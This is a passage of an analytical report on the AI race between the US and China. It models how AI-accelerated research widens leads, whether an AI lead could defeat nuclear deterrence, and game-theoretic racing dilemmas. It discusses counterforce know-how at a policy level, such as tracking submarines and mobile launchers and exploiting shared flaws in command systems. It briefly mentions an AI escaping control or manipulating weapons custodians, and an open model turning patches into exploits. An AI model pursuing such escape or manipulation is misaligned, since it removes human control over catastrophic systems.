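| Both at once | 66 | 60 | 6 | 1.2 |

The original lead accounts for only six of the 54 months. The other 48 depend on the assumption that the follower stays at normal speed for the whole year. If it speeds up at the same time as the leader, it can complete the six months of research that separate them in about five weeks.

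The third row may be the most realistic. The follower's research speeds up once its AI is as good as the leader's was at the start, which takes six months. After that, the follower stays six calendar months behind, but each of those months contains five months' worth of research. This is close to what Aschenbrenner means when he says a short lead could be decisive. Measurements like Raschka's could therefore stay flat while the real difference in ability became five times as large.

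Fivefold acceleration is only an assumption. At twice normal speed, which Anthropic said in August it had not reached, the leader would be 18 months ahead after a year if the follower did not speed up at all. That would be a serious lead, but the follower would probably be copying the leader's models and using its own AI for research. Researchers at Chinese laboratories have suggested that copying might fail at this point because AI that builds its own successors may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have.

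### When a lead becomes lasting

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, models the same problem for whole economies. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a gap between leader and follower that keeps widening, so that the follower becomes less and less able to contest the leader's position. Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size, and no test score or invention marks the moment when the advantage becomes decisive.

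AI that improves AI can widen the gap, but the model does not depend on it. A leader with more customers learns more from how they use its products, which helps it improve the products and attract more customers. It can also spend its profits on data centres and other infrastructure that the follower cannot afford. But knowledge spreads to the follower, and the leader needs time to turn money into working data centres.

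RAND ran simulations with a wide range of assumptions and found two main outcomes. In one, the forces that spread or slow progress are strong enough for the follower to catch up. In the other, the feedback that widens the lead passes a critical threshold, and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. As a simplified illustration, if feedback adds 20% to a gap each year and diffusion removes 30%, the gap halves in about seven years. If the two percentages are swapped, it doubles in about the same time.

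The evidence on which outcome is more likely is mixed. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because they give their best models away. This leaves them much less to reinvest, but their models are popular. Seven of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Distillation also helps the followers, and the steady lag in months suggests that they have kept pace with the leaders so far. AGI might change this, but the simulations cannot show whether it will, because nobody has yet observed an economy with AGI.

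RAND also found that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop a leader that is already pulling away. This gives governments a reason to act before they know which outcome they face. Economic dominance might still not be enough to coerce a country with nuclear weapons.

### From better models to stronger forces

Elbaum calls access to frontier models a necessary condition for an advantage in the field, but the military also has to integrate, test and deploy them. Approval for US military networks can take 18 months, which is longer than any measured lead over China, so American forces could receive a model after China had matched it. Hegseth's 30-day deadline would preserve more of the lead.

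Hardware also limits which models units can use. The largest open-weight models need many expensive chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the best one that fitted on a single server in September scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points below it. A drone or a forward command post would therefore have to use a model well behind the frontier or rely on a connection that an enemy could jam.

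Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War, where the coalition's lead was in equipment its soldiers already had. The low end of his estimate for that lead is 20 years. If the leader's AI research ran at five times normal speed while its rivals' stayed at normal speed, a six-month lead would take almost five years to grow to 20 years. That lead would be in AI research, and the country would still have to design, build and supply the weapons.

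Cyberattacks need much less of this, since a model that can hack is already close to being a usable weapon. But this also helps developers who are behind the leader. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

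## Technical analysis: could an AI lead defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Even a large and lasting lead in AI would not be decisive if the trailing country could still destroy the leader's cities. The second claim in the argument for racing is that AI could enable the leader to overpower even nuclear-armed rivals. Most of the weapons this would require do not exist, so the evidence consists of technical and strategic analysis, and analysts disagree sharply.

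### Why nuclear weapons limit what a lead can buy

The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest case against the claim, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He uses "AGI" for anything from current models to superintelligence, because people have made similar military predictions about all of them.

He starts from Thomas Schelling's 1966 point that a state can use nuclear weapons on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on its soldiers, its tanks and the economy that paid for them. A country with a secure second strike can destroy an enemy's cities even if its own forces lose every battle.

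Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, about 2% of China's, and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a great power to protect it. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and vastly more of everything else, yet it cannot safely invade and has had no noticeable success in forcing the Kim family to stop building weapons. Fearon concludes that even an enormous AI-driven economic boom would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

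He compares intense conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, decided by size and skill. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. The side losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the result depends at least as much on how much each side cares as on how strong it is. The auction can still end in disaster, especially over something both sides care about intensely, such as Taiwan.

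To escape this situation, a leader would need AI either to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can fire them, or to stop nearly all of those the rival does fire. Fearon thinks neither is likely.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a first strike combined with missile defense could become affordable by the mid-2030s. He lists six things an attacker must do at once: prevent launch on warning, in which the defender fires before the incoming weapons land; destroy the defender's submarines, mobile launchers and silos; intercept whatever survives; and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. In his view, none of these is physically impossible, but they have been too expensive, and AI could lower the cost by automating engineering.

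Submarines are hard to find because they can be almost anywhere in the ocean. In some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake that satellite radar can detect. Satellite lasers could detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Since satellites would detect submarines only some of the time, Pimpale would add underwater drones to follow them. This would require better autonomous drones than exist now.

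The same radar satellites could search for the trucks that carry mobile missiles. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away ten minutes after a satellite spots it, so the attacker has to keep tracking it until a weapon arrives.

All this is much easier if the attack is a surprise. In a longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, and that most nuclear powers have only a fraction of their missile submarines on patrol. A surprise attacker would therefore have to find only a handful of submarines. He thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order retaliation, but missiles from the attacker's submarines could hit inland targets in under ten.

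A worried government's quickest response may be to send more submarines to sea and disperse its launchers, which it could probably do within days or weeks. It could then add tunnels and decoys. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests using underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine, so that a searcher cannot tell which submarines are real. Fearon relays his colleague Andrew Lim's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy hunters could not follow.

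Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead to defeat a nuclear deterrent. Replacing a deterrent takes longer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States formally began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. A defender that relied only on new submarines could therefore lose its deterrent before they were ready. Dispersal and decoys would give the defender more time, but keeping forces on alert for years is expensive and makes accidents more likely.

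The software may be ready before Pimpale's date, since AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. But the satellites and drones would still have to be built, tested and launched.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Even if an attacker could find every part of a nuclear deterrent, Fearon doubts that it could be confident of destroying them all. The strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps by sensors, missiles, software and people, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. Operators of a national air traffic system, which is also very complex, can learn from experience, but an attacker would have only models and simulations. Even if a superintelligence built them, its users could not check whether the predicted chance of success was right.

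Destroying every launcher in a large nuclear arsenal would require near-perfect reliability. Suppose the defender has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 0.99^200, or about 13%, and on average two survive. To have a 99% chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need to succeed against each launcher about 99.995% of the time, or fail only once in 20,000 attempts.

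But the launchers may not be independent. If they all rely on the same command system, one flaw could stop all of them from receiving orders. If the attacker has a 50% chance of exploiting such a flaw and otherwise falls back on the original strike, its chance of avoiding retaliation rises from 13% to 57%. In the most extreme case, each launcher still has a 1% chance of surviving, but either all 200 survive or none do. The average number of survivors is still two, but the attacker has a 99% chance of facing none.

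| Illustrative assumption about the 200 launchers | Chance that none can retaliate |
|---|---|
| 99% chance of destroying each, independently | 13% |
| 99.9% chance of destroying each, independently | 82% |
| 99.995% chance of destroying each, independently | 99% |
| 99% independently, plus a 50% chance of disabling them all through one flaw | 57% |
| 99% for each, but all survive or none do | 99% |

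Shared flaws can hurt the attacker too. If its whole strike depended on one satellite network that failed, most of the defender's launchers might survive. The defender can make its own shared failures less likely by using several kinds of launcher and several ways of sending orders. A government cannot learn from the calculation which row of the table applies to it, and an attacker that guessed wrong could lose its cities.

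### Cutting off the order to retaliate

The American nuclear command system consists of more than 250 separate systems on land, at sea, in the air and in space, according to the Modern War Institute. This variety makes a single fatal flaw less likely. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) describes how the United States is replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems. Digital systems are more likely to share software flaws.

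Fearon's main answer is the air gap, which means physically separating a system from outside networks. Commanders still have to send radio messages to submarines and trucks, but he expects that strong encryption, combined with printed tables of random codes, could protect these messages. He adds that an attack on communications would have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender restored contact.

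A temporary effect might be enough if missiles were already on their way. Pimpale agrees that an attacker probably could not hack warning systems outright, but he thinks AI could find flaws that delay a warning or make leaders doubt it. An attacker that had already found such a flaw could exploit it in minutes, but modernising a command system takes years, so the defender has to prepare in advance.

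A state can prepare for an attack on its leadership by arranging to retaliate without an order from the top. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, which passes launch authority down the chain of command if an attack cuts off the leadership. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the argument that such systems strengthen deterrence. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system. These arrangements make attacking the leadership less useful, but a malfunction could start a war.

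Past cyberattacks give little reason to expect a disarming one. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. AI might change this. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, says attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their attacks, work around secrecy rules and find enough experts. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. That could allow much larger attacks, but a government trying to disarm a nuclear power would care most about predicting the effects.

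### Missile defence and industrial growth

With a good missile defence, an attacker could avoid retaliation without destroying every launcher. Suppose each of the 200 launchers has one missile, and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of intercepting each missile fired by a surviving launcher. The attacker's chance of avoiding any nuclear explosion on its territory rises from 13% to 82%.

American defences fall far short of this. Pimpale counts 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads. Even if each interceptor's success were independent of the others, the chance of stopping all 11 would be only about 63%.

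Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable to put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The United States considered a similar system, Brilliant Pebbles, in the 1980s but abandoned it because of the cost. His argument is about the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. In his example, the defence loses the arms race when a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, but it would win if AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000.

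That would be a hundredfold reduction, but his June 2026 article predicts a tenfold one. In his example, a tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Research and overheads make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three.

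Larger savings would have to come from cheaper production and parts, and Pimpale gives some reason to expect them. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000 even though its physical components may cost only a few thousand. AI could plausibly make these weapons much cheaper, but his figures don't show that it will make them cheap enough.

A leader with a much larger economy might not need cheaper interceptors. If its military budget were ten times its rival's, it could spend $10 million to counter every $1 million missile. This is the most direct way industrial growth could threaten a deterrent. Fearon's example of North Korea does not fully answer this concern, because the United States has never built a missile defence on anything like that scale. But growth takes time to turn into weapons, partly because it depends on thousands of decisions by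 people with conflicting interests, as Fearon points out. Rivals would also probably notice the launch of 100,000 interceptors into orbit.

The AI leader's rivals could respond by building more missiles, or missiles that change course unpredictably. They could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon suggests that a country could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances, apparently in part because of American missile defences. To defeat the deterrent, the AI leader would have to block all of these routes. These methods would also be very dangerous for everyone, since a bomb hidden abroad, for example, could be stolen or explode by accident.

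China has begun to expand its arsenal. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) cites a Pentagon projection that China will match the United States in deployable warheads by the mid-2030s, which is when Pimpale thinks AI might threaten deterrence. According to the Arms Control Association, China says it is also improving its early warning, its missiles' ability to penetrate defences and the survivability of its forces, partly in response to American missile defence.

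Pimpale expects an attacker with better AI to answer each countermeasure faster and more cheaply than the defender can produce the next one. That is a danger for a government that does nothing for several years, but a government that acts early has many ways to retaliate and needs only one to be reliable. On the public evidence, Fearon has the better argument about well-prepared nuclear powers.

### Limits on planning and computing

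A superintelligence might also try to win by planning better than any human general. Weisiger doubts that this would be decisive, because armies learn to be unpredictable when they face clever opponents. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was a gamble that depended on deception succeeding. If French and British generals had recognised the plan sooner, they might have cut off the attacking army. AI might be better at finding the best available gamble, but its plan could still fail.

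A defender can also be unpredictable on purpose. Suppose a navy assigns each of ten submarines to one of two patrol areas by tossing a coin. However intelligent the attacker is, it has one chance in 1,024 of guessing all ten areas. To do better, it would have to detect the submarines or intercept their orders.

Chaotic systems in nature impose similar limits because tiny measurement errors grow until prediction becomes impossible. *The Power of Intelligence* explains that quantum physics makes some of these errors unavoidable.

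Fearon cites *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), a paper on such limits by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon of RAND. It discusses the laws of physics and computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Geist applied complexity theory to a disarming strike. An attacker would have to combine reports from many sensors into one picture of where every weapon was, a task called sensor fusion. According to Fearon, Geist argues that this may be too hard for any computer, even a quantum one, and that defenders can make it as hard as they like by adding decoys.

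For example, if three sensors each report 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10<sup>36</sup> ways to match up the reports. Software can often rule out most of them quickly, but not always. Sensor fusion is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is both exact and fast in every case.

Computational complexity is a weaker barrier than it may seem, because approximate solutions to NP-hard problems can be good enough, as they are when delivery companies plan routes. However, an attacker would need almost perfect answers, and the defender could design decoys to make the problem harder. Missing information is a firmer limit, since no computer can locate a submarine that has left no trace in any sensor's data. But better sensors could pick up more traces, and complexity theory gives no way to predict how good sensors will become.

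### Could a superintelligence get around these limits?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes more radical possibilities seriously. It distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries without overcoming their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", which would put every rival at that state's mercy. A monopoly might come from a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, a way to find every mobile launcher, a complete missile defence, or something nobody has thought of yet.

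*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, compares a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison conveys the size of the imagined gap, but the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear-armed state, could not have destroyed Spanish cities in return. The paper names possible superweapons but does not show in detail how any of them would work.

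Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND worry that a "wonder weapon" might appear suddenly. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million top programmers. His example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the victim unable to respond with a cyberattack, though the victim would still have its nuclear weapons. Such a weapon would be software, so rivals might not get the years of warning that factories and satellite launches provide.

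A more general reply to Fearon and Geist is that people may not be clever enough to know what is impossible. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) illustrates this with a chimpanzee that feels safe from humans in a tree because it cannot imagine ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. A superintelligence might likewise have methods that we cannot imagine, including ways of crossing an air gap.

This is a good reply to some of the proposed limits. Helicopters break no laws of physics, so the chimpanzee's mistake was about engineering. Fearon's confidence in air gaps and printed codes is also an engineering judgement, and could be wrong. The coin toss is a stronger limit because the attacker has no practical way to get the information needed to predict the result. Fearon also admits he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash the people in charge of the weapons.

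He compares unlimited speculation about AI to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AI could do anything physics allows, no defence would work. There would also be little point in racing to build it, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. These are good reasons not to base policy on AI having unlimited powers. Unknown weapons still deserve some probability, though nobody can reliably estimate how much.

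Smaller improvements could also be dangerous. Fearon thinks a planned attack in peacetime would still be unlikely if AI reduced the damage a country expected from retaliation without eliminating it. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

### Non-nuclear states and conventional war

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Against countries without them, a leader in AI might not need a strategic monopoly, and what Hendrycks and his co-authors call subnuclear dominance could be enough.

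*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND study published in January, is a preliminary assessment of how AI could affect conventional war. It examines the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyberattack and cyber defence.

In the first contest, they expect AI to help the side with greater numbers. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* illustrates their finding with 300 advanced robotic fighters against 950 cheaper drones. Each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. Under Lanchester's square law, a combat model from the First World War, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The fighters score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500, so the drones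 win with about 300 left. The model assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy, which real battles rarely allow.

A larger force can also cost less if it is made up of robots. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a fairly simple robotic fighter would. If the same ratio applied in the example, the 950 drones would cost about a third less than the 300 fighters. This weakens the case for racing to build the best model, because the country that can manufacture the largest number of good-enough drones might win.

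The study predicts that AI will help militaries hide forces as well as find them. A military could use a "fog of war machine" to coordinate decoys and fake radio traffic, and to time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. Command would probably remain partly decentralised, because headquarters and front-line units each know things the other does not. AI could help cyber defenders by writing software with fewer flaws, but their AI systems would also become targets. CSET found no single answer to whether AI will favour cyberattack or cyber defence.

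Fearon guesses that AI will favour the defender on land once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. But the first side to use a technology well can gain territory, as Azerbaijan did when drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Weisiger expects AI to give the largest advantage against militaries that have not modernised. Against a capable opponent, new weapons would face countermeasures such as the jamming and netting that Ukraine and Russia use against drones. The leader would also lose machines quickly and have to keep replacing them.

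A state that won the war might still be unable to control the losing country. The United States defeated the armies of Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose its preferred form of government on either country. Weisiger thinks AI propaganda might make an occupation harder, because people would suspect that any message favouring the occupier came from a machine.

A lead might matter most in a limited war between nuclear powers. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which AI helps China find and hit American forces in the Western Pacific. The United States could make those forces harder to destroy by dispersing and hiding its missiles, but it would have to do so before the war. Even a temporary lead might therefore decide who controls Taiwan, although both countries could still destroy each other.

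## Game-theory models of the race

The fourth claim in the argument for racing combines a prediction, that rivals will not hold back, with a conclusion, that one must therefore race. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show what a government would have to believe for racing to be its best choice, and when a rival's restraint would change that choice. It cannot predict what Beijing or Washington will do.

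### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability, then chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster for everyone is 1 minus the winner's care, so a winner with a care level of 0.7 creates a 30% chance of disaster.

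A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI succeeds. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with full enmity know each other's capability, and one is ahead by 0.3. The leader can set its care level only as high as 0.3, because if it took any more care, the other team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. The chance of disaster is therefore 70%. A lead of 1 would let the leader be completely safe. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead leaves time for safety work, but also shows how dangerous a close race could be. At half the enmity, the same 0.3 lead would allow twice as much care.

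The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a case in which capability ranges from 0 to 2, so a team that drops every precaution makes up for half the difference in capability between the weakest possible team and the strongest.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
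| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity and more rivals both make disaster more likely. Information about where the teams stand can also raise the risk. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners than a team that doesn't know its position and so cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the outcome.

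There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners. When enmity is low and corner-cutting is very effective, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. But a later paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026), also gives reason to worry about crowded races, because it found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

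In this model, no team can rank a disaster as worse than losing. This is a serious limitation, since most people would presumably rather see a rival country win than humanity die out.

### A choice between two countries

In the model that Abraham, Kavner and Moon developed at RAND (*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025), two countries each choose once between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. One country finishes first, which is worth A, and the other finishes second, which is worth B. The odds are even if both choose the same pace, but a country that accelerates alone is more likely to win. Acceleration also harms both countries by an amount c, which covers the risks of misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

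The values in the following example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Let A be 10 and B be 2, and let a country that races alone have an 80% chance of winning. In the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues subtract c from both countries' payoffs whenever either accelerates, but here c is subtracted from both only if a country that accelerated wins.

If both hold back, each can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If both race, each can expect 6 − c. If only one races, the racer can expect 0.8 × (10 − c) + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 − 0.8c, and the other can expect 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (2 − c) = 3.6 − 0.8c.

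The next table shows the results when c is 2. Country 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| c = 2 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 6.8 |
| Country 1 races | 6.8, 2 | 4, 4 |

Each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 6.8 instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 4 instead of 2 if the other races. Yet if both race they get 4 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back would not be enough to solve it, because each country would gain by breaking the promise even if it knew that the other would keep it.

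Doubling the cost changes the game.

| c = 4 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 0.4, 5.2 |
| Country 1 races | 5.2, 0.4 | 2, 2 |

If one country holds back, the other now does best by holding back too, since it gets a payoff of 6 instead of 5.2. If one country races, the other still does best by racing, since it gets 2 instead of 0.4. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt or a coordination game, in which both countries want to hold back, but only if they trust each other to do the same.

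The boundaries depend on p, the chance that a country racing alone will win. Racing is the best reply to restraint if c is below (p − 0.5)(A − B)/p, which is 3 in this example. It is the best reply to racing if c is below (p − 0.5)(A − B)/(1 − p), which is 12. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 3 and a trust dilemma when c is between 3 and 12. Above 12, a country should hold back even if it is sure that its rival is racing, because a 20% chance of winning safely and sparing both countries c would matter more than better odds of coming first.

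Since c is an average, it combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. If a hastily built AGI had a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a c of 3 would correspond to a loss of 20 in the catastrophe, twice the value of first place. A c of 12 would correspond to a loss of 80.

Under the original RAND rule, the only boundary is at 2.4, with a prisoner's dilemma below it and a trust dilemma above it. Racing is always the best reply to racing, because a country whose rival has accelerated incurs c whatever it does. This rule makes sense if the main danger is that the race itself will lead to war. If the main danger is that the winner will lose control of its AI, the rule in the worked example seems more realistic, because a careful winner would prevent the catastrophe.

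The fourth claim holds up well in a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a government should race if it is certain its rival will, and the same is true of the rival. A government that announces it will race no matter what may lead its rival to race too, and so make the claim true.

### How much trust is enough?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They direct their argument at people who think superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear powers. A more powerful AI gives rivals more reason to attack its makers first, is more dangerous if it escapes control, and makes it easier for the people in charge of it to take over their own country. People who think the prize is large because superintelligence would be decisive should therefore also think c is large.

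Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both countries hold back and 1 each if both race. A country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table seems to swap the last two numbers, but the intended order is clear from the text.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement.

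This conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. In the worked example, a country needs to be 67% confident that its rival will show restraint when c is 4, but only 17% confident when c is 8. When c is just above 3, it needs near certainty, so such a trust dilemma would be almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing would be rational. In this case, the United States believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, racing is the smaller risk, even though it is 80% confident that China would hold back.

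### Why the models disagree

Some models produce a prisoner's dilemma because they leave out the possibility of catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so slowing down for safety can only reduce that security. The paper's justification is that being dominated is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a more distant one. Anyone who finds that convincing will think c is close to zero, but the model provides no evidence that it is.

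*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, also begins with a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. The competition gets worse when Root adds "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a preemptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes existential risks that build up over time. Including these risks has much the same effect as raising c in the worked example.

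People also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefits of winning. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher, responds to Hunter Ash, who opposes slowing AI. Ash had written that an agreement could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". He argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that has held back cannot retaliate.

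In the teacher's model, neither country gains or loses anything if both refrain from building superintelligence. A country that builds it alone either wins or causes doom, by losing control of it and harming everyone. A country can expect to benefit from breaking an agreement not to build it only if the chance of doom is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm done by doom. If the two are equally large, the threshold is 50%, as Ash thought. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

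This boundary separates building alone from keeping a mutual agreement. A country doesn't lose the race in either case, so how bad losing would be does not affect the boundary. But the fear of losing does increase the trust a country needs before it will hold back. One reader also objected that a leader might consider winning as good as doom is bad, especially if the leader hoped that superintelligence would cure ageing. Ash's 50% might be about right for such a leader.

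Countries may also start from unequal positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for this and finds four "strategic worlds". In its model, a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C. A country that pauses to maximise safety runs no risk of causing a catastrophe, while one that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing one. When the countries are equally capable, the formulas give three of the worlds, and the boundaries between them depend on how much the winner gains and how uncertain it is that superintelligence can be built.

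| Two equally capable countries | Both race ("Preemption") | Restraint needs trust ("Trust") | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| Loser gets 30% as much as winner, low uncertainty | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

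The fourth world, "Subversion", appears when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both were equally careful, the winner takes all, uncertainty is low and C is 2. The leader does best to pause even if the other country races, since it would still win about 62% of the time. The trailing country does best to race even if the leader pauses, because cutting corners is its best hope of overtaking. If the United States is the leader, this suggests that it can be careful and still probably win, but it doesn't suggest that China will be careful too.

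Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. The surveys support taking the risk seriously, but the model requires an estimate of how much of it a pause would remove. If racing and winning carried a 5% risk instead, the boundary in the first row would rise from 1.6 to 2.9, making a prisoner's dilemma more likely. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. Their affiliation doesn't affect the mathematics, but it is a reason to check the assumptions carefully.

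### If the rival will deploy anyway

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) concludes that fear of a catastrophe may not slow a race, however large the catastrophe would be. In the model, the country that deploys AGI first takes nearly the whole prize, but both countries suffer equally if the AI turns out to be unsafe. The expected loss from a catastrophe is therefore the same whether a country goes first or second, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

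For example, suppose an AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, costs 1 to deploy, and would cause a catastrophe costing each country 20 if it were unsafe. Deploying it is better than nobody deploying only if the prize exceeds 6.25, but going first is better than going second if the prize exceeds just 1.25. If the prize is between these values, a country will deploy the AGI even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the catastrophe cost each country 40, the region would run from 1.25 to 11.25.

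The catastrophe cancels out because Tan assumes that, if one country waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AGI. In a nuclear stand-off, by contrast, a country that refrains from attacking can usually expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. The catastrophe would no longer cancel out if waiting encouraged a rival to wait too, or gave it time to make its AGI safer. Tan explains that this model is about a race that has already begun, whereas Abraham and colleagues consider the decision to start one. The suicide region is therefore a good reason to avoid entering such a race, but it doesn't show that the United States and China are already in one.

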